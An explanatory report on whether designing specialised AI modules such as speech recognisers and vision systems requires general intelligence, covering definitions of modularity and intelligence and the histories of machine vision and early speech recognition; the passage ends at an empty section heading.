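# Is general intelligence needed to design specialised AI modules?

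## What do "general intelligence", "specialised module" and "design" mean here?

A speech recogniser is a computer program that turns recordings of spoken language into text. It cannot do other jobs, such as planning a journey, learning chess or working out why a bicycle squeaks. The engineers who built it can learn to do all of these, and they used the same broad ability to study acoustics, collect recordings, write code and investigate the errors of early versions. They used general intelligence to build a program that has none. The same is true of programs that recognise objects in photographs or control a robot's limbs.

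Making a specialised system does not necessarily require general intelligence. Evolution produced hearing and sight without an engineer, and some computer programs now find designs by trial and error. It is therefore an open question what sort of designer a specialised system needs, and some forecasts about AI depend on the answer. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. Sotala suggested that such a mind could design new mental modules for itself, each fitted to a particular task, and might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain. How plausible this is depends on how much intelligence it takes to design the modules.

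### Modules

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what "module" means. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word a strict sense, listing nine features he thought typical of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed place in the brain. He later treated another of the nine, encapsulation, as the most essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, an encapsulated system can use only its input and its own store of information during processing, not information stored elsewhere in the mind. This sense fits machines badly. Engineers can choose whether a speech recogniser may consult the user's address book to spell a surname, and it would be odd if that choice determined whether the recogniser is a module.

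Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), instead define modules by functional specialisation. Each module has a particular job and accepts only inputs in a certain format, whatever they are about. The mechanism for perceiving speech accepts only representations of sound waves, and the one for judging how many things are in view accepts only scenes already divided into distinct objects. They apply this even to modus ponens, the seemingly general rule of logic that derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p", because it works only on statements of the if–then form. A module will therefore process things outside its original purpose if the format is right, as when people see a face in a cloud.

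Barrett and Kurzban were writing about evolved minds, and their definition includes natural selection. Sotala extended the idea of functional specialisation to artificial minds, where the natural selection part does not apply.

The remaining definition is broad, perhaps too broad. Barrett and Kurzban see no natural line between domain-specific and domain-general mechanisms, and Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, would rather drop the word. Among engineered systems, the breadth is especially a problem for language models. A language model that accepts only text has an input format as restricted as a speech recogniser's, yet text can state almost any task. Input format alone therefore can't distinguish the two, so a module's job must also be narrow. In this report, "module" means a system, or part of a system, that handles one kind of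 information or task.

### Why specialised modules work well

Sotala argues for specialisation on the grounds that an unrestricted problem has infinitely many possible solutions, and a system with no predisposition to treat its information in the right way fails to find a good one. Real problems have regularities, and an efficient solution exploits them. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of towns is very hard in general, but trivial if all the towns lie along one straight road. A program that assumes this layout will beat any general route-finder for as long as the assumption holds.

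Sotala takes a less artificial example, vision, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A blue object reflects quite different wavelengths under yellow light than in daylight, but people see it as blue in both. A visual module can do this by extracting features of the scene that stay constant when the lighting changes.

Engineering evidence also supports Sotala's argument. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point to AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein structure, which made dramatic gains with an architecture and training procedure built for that task. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a single network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for the network's capacity. They grant that training on several tasks improves performance when the tasks share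 an underlying structure. The benefit of specialisation therefore depends on what a task has in common with related tasks, and Sotala's argument is better read as describing a strong tendency than a law.

Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish between a designer's knowledge of a domain and a system's specialisation in it. They expect that as computing power grows, people will need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, though the system will still benefit from specialising in proteins. A designer without deep knowledge of a domain can therefore still build a narrow product for it.

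Sotala's argument compares finished modules and leaves open how they come to contain information about the regularities they exploit. For example, a module that exploits the constancy of colour must contain information about light and surfaces. That information may have come from an engineer's notes, a million labelled photographs or many generations of natural selection. Here, "design" means whatever process puts such information into the module. The designer may be a person, a research community, evolution, a search program or an AI model.

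### General intelligence

The most widely used definition comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which condensed some seventy earlier definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explains the phrase "wide range". Intelligence shows in situations that nobody could wholly anticipate, and is "not the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment".

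Their mathematical version covers every environment that a computer could simulate. For an agent π it reads

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. A speech recogniser would score next to nothing, because there is next to nothing it can do in almost any of these environments. The formula is of little use for testing anything real, since no procedure can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as only a theoretical definition.

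In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by achievement at all. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at any known task by writing in their own knowledge of it or by supplying more training data, and that neither makes the system better at anything else. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game, but it would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example from the same period. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players well below champion standard had found ways to beat it reliably.

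So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His measure counts information. Take the shortest program that does a task well enough. The *priors* are the share of that program which the learning system already contains before it sees any data. *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training, on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program still missing after one puts together the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero when the simplest answer to the training examples also works on everything that comes later, and high when later situations differ a great deal from the practised ones. If one leaves out Chollet's weights for the level of skill and the value of the task, the score on one task is

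generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of such scores over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose the shortest adequate program for recognising spoken digits is 1,000 bits long (an invented figure), and three learning systems end up recognising digits equally well.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
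| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A's engineers wrote 800 of the 1,000 bits into it, which left little to learn or generalise. B began with 200 bits and got the rest from recordings. C also began with 200 bits but learns slowly, so it needed the same lessons repeatedly, and each repetition counted as experience. A customer who only wants digits recognised has no reason to prefer any of the three. Their scores differ by a factor of five because A's engineers had supplied most of the information beforehand.

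Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises two difficulties for definitions of this kind. First, many studies find that children learn better than adults, so intelligence defined as learning efficiency would decline with age, which doesn't match how people use the word. Second, learners do not improve at a constant rate: one student may quickly reach 90 per cent and then stall while a slower one catches up. Chollet partly answers the second difficulty by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill, though the ranking may then change with the level chosen. The first seems to stand, and if anything his formula makes it worse, because adults have more prior knowledge, which lowers their score. But that objection concerns the everyday meaning of "intelligence", which we don't need for a question about designers. We can combine the breadth of Legg and Hutter's definition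 with Chollet's emphasis on acquiring skill. General intelligence here means the ability to acquire skill at many different and unfamiliar tasks, as distinct from skill at any one of them.

### The researchers and the chess program

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, means–ends analysis and several varieties of learning. Many people at the time expected that a machine would need all of these to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through sequences of moves and replies, and it could do nothing else. Chollet comments that chess does involve those abilities in humans. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. We can therefore reasonably infer that ability from good play in a person, but not in a machine.

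It was the researchers who showed general ability. Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence, which took place in the people writing the chess program, from the artefact it produced. He says a program that merely records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. His example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its author had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the answer, so in effect the author had taken the test.

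For programs that learn from data, Chollet distinguishes the training procedure, which may have some intelligence, from the frozen network it produces, which has only skill. But the developers' knowledge can get into the training procedure too. Ordinary tests do not detect this, because they use held-back examples that are new to the system but may have been familiar to the developer. Chollet proposes a stricter standard that treats the developer as part of the system. This "developer-aware generalization" is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. If an engineer writes rules after listening to a thousand recordings, a fair test uses recordings that the engineer has never heard.

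That is useful for assessing any claim that a module came about without intelligence, because it requires asking what the people involved already knew. It does not settle whether those people were indispensable. Deep Blue's history shows where the general intelligence was, but a different process might have produced a comparable program without it.

### Are people general?

All of this assumes that human engineers have general intelligence, which some prominent researchers deny. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reported. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they are unaware of the problems they can't think of. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was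 "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors set out the case at length in their paper. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people adapt superbly within that range and poorly outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet ordinary computers now play far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are bad at it.

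They report that Hassabis replied, and Elon Musk agreed, that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In Hassabis's view, the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, is general. Given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

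Much of this disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Hassabis lets the resources grow without limit and LeCun's side keeps them as they are, but on either assumption people can learn a remarkable variety of things that their ancestors never met. Chollet had already taken a middle position. He calls humans general "in a limited sense", noting that people find good short routes through a small set of points almost at a glance, but do badly when asked for the longest route and can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, add that generality has a great many dimensions, since there are many possible goals and environments and any way of weighing them against one another is arbitrary. "Human level" is therefore a rough expression that describes a profile of strengths and weaknesses more than a point on a scale.

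For a question about designers, the Carlsen example supports the opposite conclusion from the one its authors intend. They remark that with modern computers it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats Carlsen. The people who write such programs are poor players compared with the programs, but this did not stop them from building them, and the ability to get round a weakness by making something is a large part of what people mean by human generality. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point by noting that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, inside metal shells of their own design. It also concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

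### Four ways to obtain a module

How much the designer has to know depends on how the module is made. In hand-engineering, people study the task, work out rules or features and write them down. A hand-engineered speech recogniser might contain a rule that links energy in certain frequency bands to a particular vowel. The people who build such a program have to know almost all the information about speech that it contains.

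With learning, much of that information comes from data. People still choose a structure, usually a neural network (a large set of connected simple numerical units), and an objective, such as making as few transcription errors as possible. An algorithm then uses recordings to adjust the network's parameters until the errors fall. People need to know that this structure and objective suit the problem, but they don't need to know which frequencies mark which vowel.

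Automated search also hands part of that choice to a program. People define a search space, which is the set of designs the program may try, and an evaluator, which is an automatic test that scores each candidate. The program proposes candidates, keeps the better ones, varies them and tries again. It may find an arrangement that no engineer had thought of, but only within the search space, and the quality of the result is limited by how well the evaluator's score measures what makes a good recogniser.

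The newest route starts from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data. A developer adapts it to one task, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A few hours of recordings in a rare dialect may be enough, because the model has already learned a good deal about speech. In Chollet's terms its priors are high, so a full account of the design includes the people who trained the foundation model. A foundation model can also be the designer rather than the raw material, as when it writes the program code for a new recogniser.

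Real projects mix these routes freely, and so far people have had a hand in all of them, if only in choosing the goal.

### Three separate questions

"Does a module need an intelligent designer?" combines several questions, the most basic of which is whether designing a module takes any general intelligence at all. Capable engineers built today's recognisers, which shows that general intelligence is sufficient but not that it is necessary. A sensible answer also has to limit time and computing power, since blindly enumerating programs would eventually produce a speech recogniser, but would take too long to be useful. The answer also depends heavily on whether evolution counts as intelligent. Chollet observes that evolution, like markets and science as an institution, can fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people withhold the word because these things are not human-like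 enough. If evolution does count, the answer is "yes" almost by definition.

Whether human-level intelligence is enough to design a specialised module is a separate question, and the history of engineering provides direct evidence on it. A working speech recogniser, for example, shows that it is enough for speech recognition. But "human level" can mean the ability of one skilled person or that of a whole research community over several decades, and Chollet notes that people who pool their efforts or use outside aids can solve problems that individuals cannot. In this report, "human level" means the ability of one skilled person unless stated otherwise.

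Some modules may be beyond human designers altogether. Success with speech or vision cannot rule this out, because people chose those projects partly for being within reach. People can design modules for tasks they perform badly, as the chess programs show, so an example would have to be a module that people could not *design*, for instance because they could not say what a good version would do or recognise one when they had it. Sotala describes a candidate, again from Yudkowsky, called a "codic cortex", which would perceive program code as the visual cortex perceives a scene. Two differently written programs for the same sequence of numbers would look alike to it, as a blue cup looks blue in any light. Sotala offers this as speculation and does not claim that human engineers would be unable to build it.

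## How did people build machine vision, and how long did it take?

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Nothing in the grid marks where a cup stops and the table behind it starts, so a vision system has to work that out. People began trying to build such systems in the early 1960s, and in 2015 a machine first scored better than a person on a well-known test of naming objects in photographs. Over that half-century, designers gradually wrote less knowledge about images into their systems by hand and left more of it to training on examples.

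### The Summer Vision Project

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's artificial intelligence group, planned for the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert, 1966, *The Summer Vision Project*). He divided the system into pieces that individuals could write separately. The programs would first split a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by comparing them with a list of known ones.

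The schedule was short. By the end of July the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups. People had to supply all the knowledge. For example, the memo describes a cylinder as having one face with a smooth convex outline and another with two straight and two curved sides, with opposite sides parallel.

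Many people in the field tell this story as a joke about researchers who expected students to solve vision in one summer. Sweeney (2016) repeated it on a university mailing list in *50 years of computer vision*, and the computer scientist Matthew Turk replied that it was only partly true. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, had told a class Turk attended that the group was not so naive and that the memo described one specific project. The memo's wording supports Turk, since the plan covered only part of one system and a limited list of objects, but the timetable was still far too optimistic.

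Technology Review's *the tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) described the group's computer, which could use a camera and a mechanical arm to locate blocks on a table, sort them by size and stack them into a tower. But a year later, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote in the group's *1968–1969 Progress Report* that past attempts at computer analysis of scenes had, with very few exceptions, been "rather fruitless".

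They also explained why, using examples such as a picture of three white cubes against a dark background. Brightness changes sharply at the outer edges of the cubes, but it also changes at a highlight, a shadow, the reflection of one cube in another and a spot of dirt. A program that looks only at a small patch often can't tell which of these it has found. Most earlier systems cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects, always in that order. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next, and by the end they had swamped the result.

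To fix this, they used knowledge about objects to guide the search for edges. If the outline of a shape has an inward corner, for instance, a line probably runs from that corner into the shape. Checking for one faint line in a known place takes much less computation than searching the whole picture for faint lines. This helped with blocks, but somebody had to think of every rule.

Four years later, in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) told their military funders that the MIT vision system could still deal only with flat-faced objects with uniform surfaces. It could now handle blocks that partly hid one another, which the 1966 plan had not included in its goals for July. It still could not handle the balls and cylinders that the plan had included in those goals. The next goals included a machine that could find and replace a faulty diode on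 an unfamiliar circuit board when told to in ordinary English. They said they would be surprised if any of their goals took as much as three years.

Being able to see helped these researchers very little, because people can't observe the steps their own visual system uses to find an edge or ignore a shadow. The researchers had to work out those steps by general reasoning, much as they would have for a sense they lacked.

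### Canny's edge detector

By the 1980s researchers had written many programs for finding edges, mostly by trying filters that seemed sensible. John Canny, also at MIT, began by asking what a good edge detector should do. *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection* (Canny, 1986) set three requirements. A detector should miss few real edges and mark few false ones, mark each edge close to its true position, and mark each edge only once.

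Canny turned these requirements into formulas and used them to compare filters, which are patterns of weights that the computer slides across the picture, taking a weighted sum at each position. He found from the formulas that the first two requirements conflict. Making a filter *w* times wider makes it √*w* times better at distinguishing a step in brightness from noise, but √*w* times less accurate at locating the step.

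The method that came out of this has four steps.

1. **Smooth.** The program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with the nearest counting most. This removes much of the random speckle that a camera adds.
2. **Take gradients.** At each pixel the program measures how steeply brightness changes across and down the picture. If the two figures are 30 and 40, the strength of the edge is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and their ratio gives its direction.
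3. **Thin.** Smoothing spreads an edge over several pixels. Moving across one, the strengths might read 10, 35, 50, 35, 10. The program keeps only the peak of 50.
4. **Threshold.** The program now has to discard weak edges, which are mostly noise. Suppose the strengths along one real edge are 52, 47, 38, 44 and 55. A single cut-off at 45 would break it in the middle. Canny used two cut-offs, say 50 and 20. Any point above 50 counts as an edge, and so does any point above 20 that is connected to one through other such points. The whole edge survives, while an isolated point of strength 30 disappears.

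The third requirement shows how much of the work was human judgement. Under the first two alone, the best filter for detecting a step in brightness just subtracts the average on one side from the average on the other. On a noisy picture, this filter responds several times around a single edge. Canny saw that the first two formulas didn't rule this out, so he added a third that did. A computer then searched numerically for the best filter under all three. Canny replaced that filter with a simpler curve that was about 20 per cent worse on the combined measure of detection and position, because it needed much less computation. So even in this classic piece of hand-engineering, a person defined the goal and an automatic search found part of the answer.

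The detector's derivation assumes that an edge is straight over a short distance, which is false at corners, and that the noise is random, which is false of many textures such as grass or cloth. More importantly, the detector finds only changes in brightness. The rim of a cup, a stripe painted on the cup and the shadow beside it all come out as lines, and another program has to decide what each line represents.

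### SIFT and the Viola–Jones face detector

One way round that difficulty is to look for small, distinctive patches instead of outlines. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004) describes David Lowe's four-stage method for doing this, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). The program looks for spots that stand out from their surroundings at some level of blur, discards the unstable ones, and gives each remaining spot a direction based on the brightness gradients around it. It then describes the patch around each spot relative to the spot's size and direction, so the description stays much the same when the object is nearer, further away or turned on its side.

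The description is a list of 128 numbers. The program divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records, for each of the 16 squares, how much gradient points in each of eight directions. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 such patches. To recognise an object, the program looks up each patch in a database made from photographs of known objects. As few as three matches can be enough if they agree on the object's position, size and angle.

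Lowe settled many of SIFT's details by experiment. One rule keeps a match only if it is clearly better than the second-best candidate, with a distance no more than 0.8 times as large. In Lowe's tests, this removed 90 per cent of false matches and fewer than 5 per cent of correct ones. SIFT also built on earlier work by others, including a corner detector by Hans Moravec in 1981, an improved one by Chris Harris and Mike Stephens in 1988, and a 1997 demonstration by Cordelia Schmid and Roger Mohr that image patches around corners could identify pictures in a large database.

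SIFT could recognise a particular toy frog partly hidden behind other objects, but it could not recognise frogs in general. It was reliable for flat, textured surfaces turned by up to about 50 degrees, but for solid objects the limit was about 30. Lowe suggested that future systems should learn the features for broad categories of object, because objects within a category vary so much in appearance.

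By then a face detector had already moved part of the way towards learning. Viola and Jones introduced it in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) and described it more fully in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). They used very simple features, each computed by adding up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracting the brightness in the rectangle next to it. Such a feature can use the fact that, for example, the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 of these features, and nobody could say in advance which would be useful.

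A learning algorithm called AdaBoost selected the features. It was trained on 4,916 faces that people had marked by hand and many picture fragments without faces. The algorithm picks the feature that best separates the two groups, gives more weight to the examples that this feature gets wrong, then picks the next feature and repeats. The final detector used 6,060 features in 38 stages. The first stage has only two features, yet it discards about half of the fragments without faces while keeping nearly every face. Because the early stages discard most fragments, the detector needed only eight features per fragment on average, and it ran at 15 pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

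On a standard set of 130 pictures containing 507 faces, the detector found 91.4 per cent of the faces, with 50 false alarms. It worked only for the kind of face in its training set. It became unreliable when a head tilted by more than about 15 degrees or turned by more than about 45, and it usually failed if something covered the eyes. Detecting cars would have required a new collection of labelled pictures, but no new theory of cars.

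### From the cat's brain to convolutional networks

Another line of work was modelled on biology. In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat spots of light and dark while recording from single cells in the part of its brain that handles vision. For hours they got no response. Then, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts, they slid in a glass slide with a black dot and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell had responded to the faint line of shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

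Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, distinguished two kinds of cell. Simple cells respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while complex cells respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a larger area. They suggested that each kind gets its properties by combining signals from simpler cells earlier in the visual pathway.

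Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this idea into an artificial network. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes the network, which alternates two types of layer. Each unit in the first type detects a small pattern, and units that detect the same pattern share the same connection strengths, so the network can detect it anywhere. Each unit in the second type responds if any of a group of neighbouring detectors does, so the pattern's exact position matters less. After three pairs of layers, a single unit responds to a whole digit wherever it appears.

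Fukushima showed the network five digits, 20 times each, without telling it which was which. The network learned to respond to each digit with a different unit, even when the digit was shifted or somewhat distorted. It could learn all ten digits only with carefully adjusted settings. Fukushima thought a larger network would do better but didn't have enough computer memory to try one. Hubel and Wiesel's account of the brain had suggested a useful structure for the network, although Fukushima acknowledged that the account was not entirely correct.

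In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar structure to read handwritten postcodes. They used labelled examples and backpropagation, a method that calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error and then adjusts all the connections to reduce it. After training on about 7,300 digits, the network misread 5 per cent of new ones. By the late 1990s its successors were reading millions of bank cheques a day.

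These are called convolutional networks, after the operation that their pattern-detecting layers carry out. In this small example of the operation, the strip of picture on the left is dark (0) on one side and bright (9) on the other, and the filter on the right has nine weights.

```
0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
```

The filter starts over the first three columns, multiplies each number by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. The left column gives 0, the middle column gives 0 because its weights are zero, and the right column gives 9 + 9 + 9, so the total is 27. One step to the right, the total is again 27. After another step, the filter covers only bright pixels, and the total is −27 + 27 = 0. The output is 27, 27, 0, which is high near the edge and zero where the picture is uniform.

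If the edge moves one column to the right, the output becomes 0, 27, 27. A second type of layer, called a pooling layer, can then keep only the largest of the three numbers. This is 27 in both cases, so the next layer receives the same signal even though the edge has moved. Canny derived the weights of an edge filter mathematically, whereas the weights in a convolutional network start as random numbers and training adjusts them.

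### AlexNet and ImageNet

Convolutional networks did well on digits, but for years they had little success with ordinary photographs. Labelled pictures were scarce, and Shadbolt (2022) notes in *From So Simple a Beginning* that data for visual recognition were limited and expensive until the web made billions of images available. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues used the web to assemble ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, and paid online workers to check what each one showed. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories, for training. Programs could make five guesses for each test picture, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong.

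The early winners of the ImageNet competition combined hand-designed features, such as SIFT, with a learned classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team. Within two years nearly every competitor was using convolutional networks.

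| Year | Winning entry | Error (five guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.2% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.6% |

AlexNet's designers still made many decisions. They chose an architecture with eight layers of adjustable connections, five of them convolutional, and they chose the sizes of the filters. They chose the objective, called the loss, which penalised the network for giving the correct category a low probability. They also added mirror-image copies of the training pictures so that the network would learn to classify a cat the same way whether it faced left or right. Other people had chosen the 1,000 categories and labelled the pictures.

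Training then took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and set about 60 million connection strengths. Although nobody had programmed the network to detect edges, many of the filters in its first layer became detectors for edges at various angles, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats and the filter Canny had derived. Later layers responded to more complicated patterns that no engineer had described.

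### The human score

The common claim that machines reached human level on ImageNet in 2015 is based on a comparison with one person. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, choosing from an on-screen list of 1,000 categories. He got 5.1 per cent wrong. A second volunteer, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12 per cent wrong. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a network with an error rate of 4.9 per cent.

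The test favours machines in some ways. About 120 of the categories are dog breeds, which few people can tell apart, whereas a network learns each breed from hundreds of examples. Many of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in specialist knowledge and memory more than from failures of sight. More than a third involved fine distinctions like those between breeds, and he made about another quarter because he had not realised that the right category was on the list.

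The networks' scores also depended on the test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new pictures by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. With only one guess per picture, existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original ones. The 2015 result was a milestone on one benchmark, but it did not show that machines could see as well as people.

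| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Larry Roberts's doctoral thesis at MIT analyses photographs of flat-faced solids |
| 1966 | MIT's Summer Vision Project |
| 1973 | MIT's system still handles only plain, flat-faced objects |
| 1980 | Fukushima's neocognitron recognises a few digits |
| 1986 | Canny publishes the edge detector |
| 1989 | LeCun's convolutional network reads handwritten postcodes |
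| 2001 | Viola and Jones detect faces in real time |
| 2004 | Lowe publishes the full account of SIFT |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition |
| 2015 | Networks pass the 5.1 per cent human figure on ImageNet |

How long it took therefore depends on the task. Reading digits and finding faces looking straight at the camera took roughly 25 to 40 years from Roberts's thesis, and naming the main object in a photograph took 52 years.

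### Specialist and general models since 2025

Vision systems can now do much more than name one object. They can mark which pixels belong to each object (segmentation), draw a box around each object (detection), and estimate how far away each part of the scene is (depth estimation). Specialised models do all of these tasks, and general models that handle text and images together can also do them to some extent.

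In November 2025 Meta released SAM 3, a specialised segmentation model. A user types a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the model outlines every match in a picture or video. Meta tested it on a new benchmark that also includes phrases for things that are not in the picture. SAM 3 scored 54 out of 100, human annotators scored 73, and Google's general model Gemini 2.5 scored 13.

Rahul Ramachandran and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL made a broader comparison in 2025. Most of the general models they tested could answer only in text, so the researchers broke each task into simple questions, such as which of two patches was further from the camera. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 77 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with one guess, against 91 per cent for a specialist model. It scored 61 against 91 on a standard measure of detection, and 45 against 66 on one of segmentation.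 The general models were worse at judging depth and the angles of surfaces than at identifying objects, though newer models that reason at length before answering did better on geometry. Companies have since replaced all the models in this test, so the gaps may now be smaller.

Developers train video generators to produce realistic film clips, but Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that one of them, Veo 3, could also perform many traditional vision tasks on request. Nobody had trained it to find edges, but when the researchers asked it to turn photographs into drawings of their edges, it scored 0.77 on a standard edge-detection test, taking the best of ten attempts. The best specialised detector scored 0.90.

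## How did people build speech recognition, and how long did it take?

Speech reaches a microphone as a continuous change in air pressure, with no gap between most words. The same word also sounds different depending on the speaker, the speed and the words around it. A recogniser has to work out where each word starts and ends, and which word it is. Engineers started in 1952 with a machine that recognised single spoken digits. In 2016 a machine first matched professional transcribers on a test of ordinary telephone conversation, though researchers disputed how well the test had measured the transcribers' accuracy.

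### Audrey and the ARPA programme

In 1952 three Bell Laboratories engineers, Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, built a circuit called Audrey that recognised the ten spoken digits. It split the sound into two frequency bands and counted how often the signal in each band crossed zero, which gives a rough measure of the strongest frequency there. Together the two measures traced a pattern for each digit, and the circuit picked the best match from ten stored patterns. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (1952) gives its accuracy as 97 to 99 per cent for one speaker. The engineers had to study each new person's speech and adjust the circuit to suit it. It took until 1975 for Bell Labs to describe, in *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System*, a machine that recognised digits accurately without training on each new voice.

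By then ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was funding a more ambitious five-year programme. A group of scientists that included Allen Newell had set its targets in 1971, and Reddy lists them in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. A system was to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

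Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University met the targets in September 1976 with a system called Harpy. The designers first built a single network from the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the ways words run together. Each path through the network was one permitted sentence, pronounced in one permitted way. Harpy compared each segment of a recording with stored templates of speech sounds and followed the paths that fitted. After each segment it dropped every path that scored much worse than the best one, a method called beam search. When retrieving documents by voice with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, it got 3 per cent of words and 5 per cent of meanings wrong.

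Those templates were fitted to individual speakers. In a separate test on strings of digits, Harpy's error rate rose from 2 to 7 per cent when it used the same templates for everyone. The grammar also made the task easier. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calculated that the ARPA grammar left a recogniser with the equivalent of about two equally likely words to choose from at each point. The figure was seven in the first test at IBM, where he ran a rival group. However, his sample sentences are about ships and Harpy's task was about documents, so he may have been remembering a different grammar.

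Reddy also says progress was slow because a designer had to make 10 to 15 major decisions, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options. This allowed between a million and a hundred million different systems. The choices affected one another, so nobody could test them one at a time. The group therefore built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I got 45 per cent of words wrong over a range of tasks. Dragon was more accurate but 5 to 10 times slower, and Harpy combined the best features of both. Reddy compares this approach to beam search because the group pursued a few promising designs at once and dropped the rest.

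### The statistical turn at IBM

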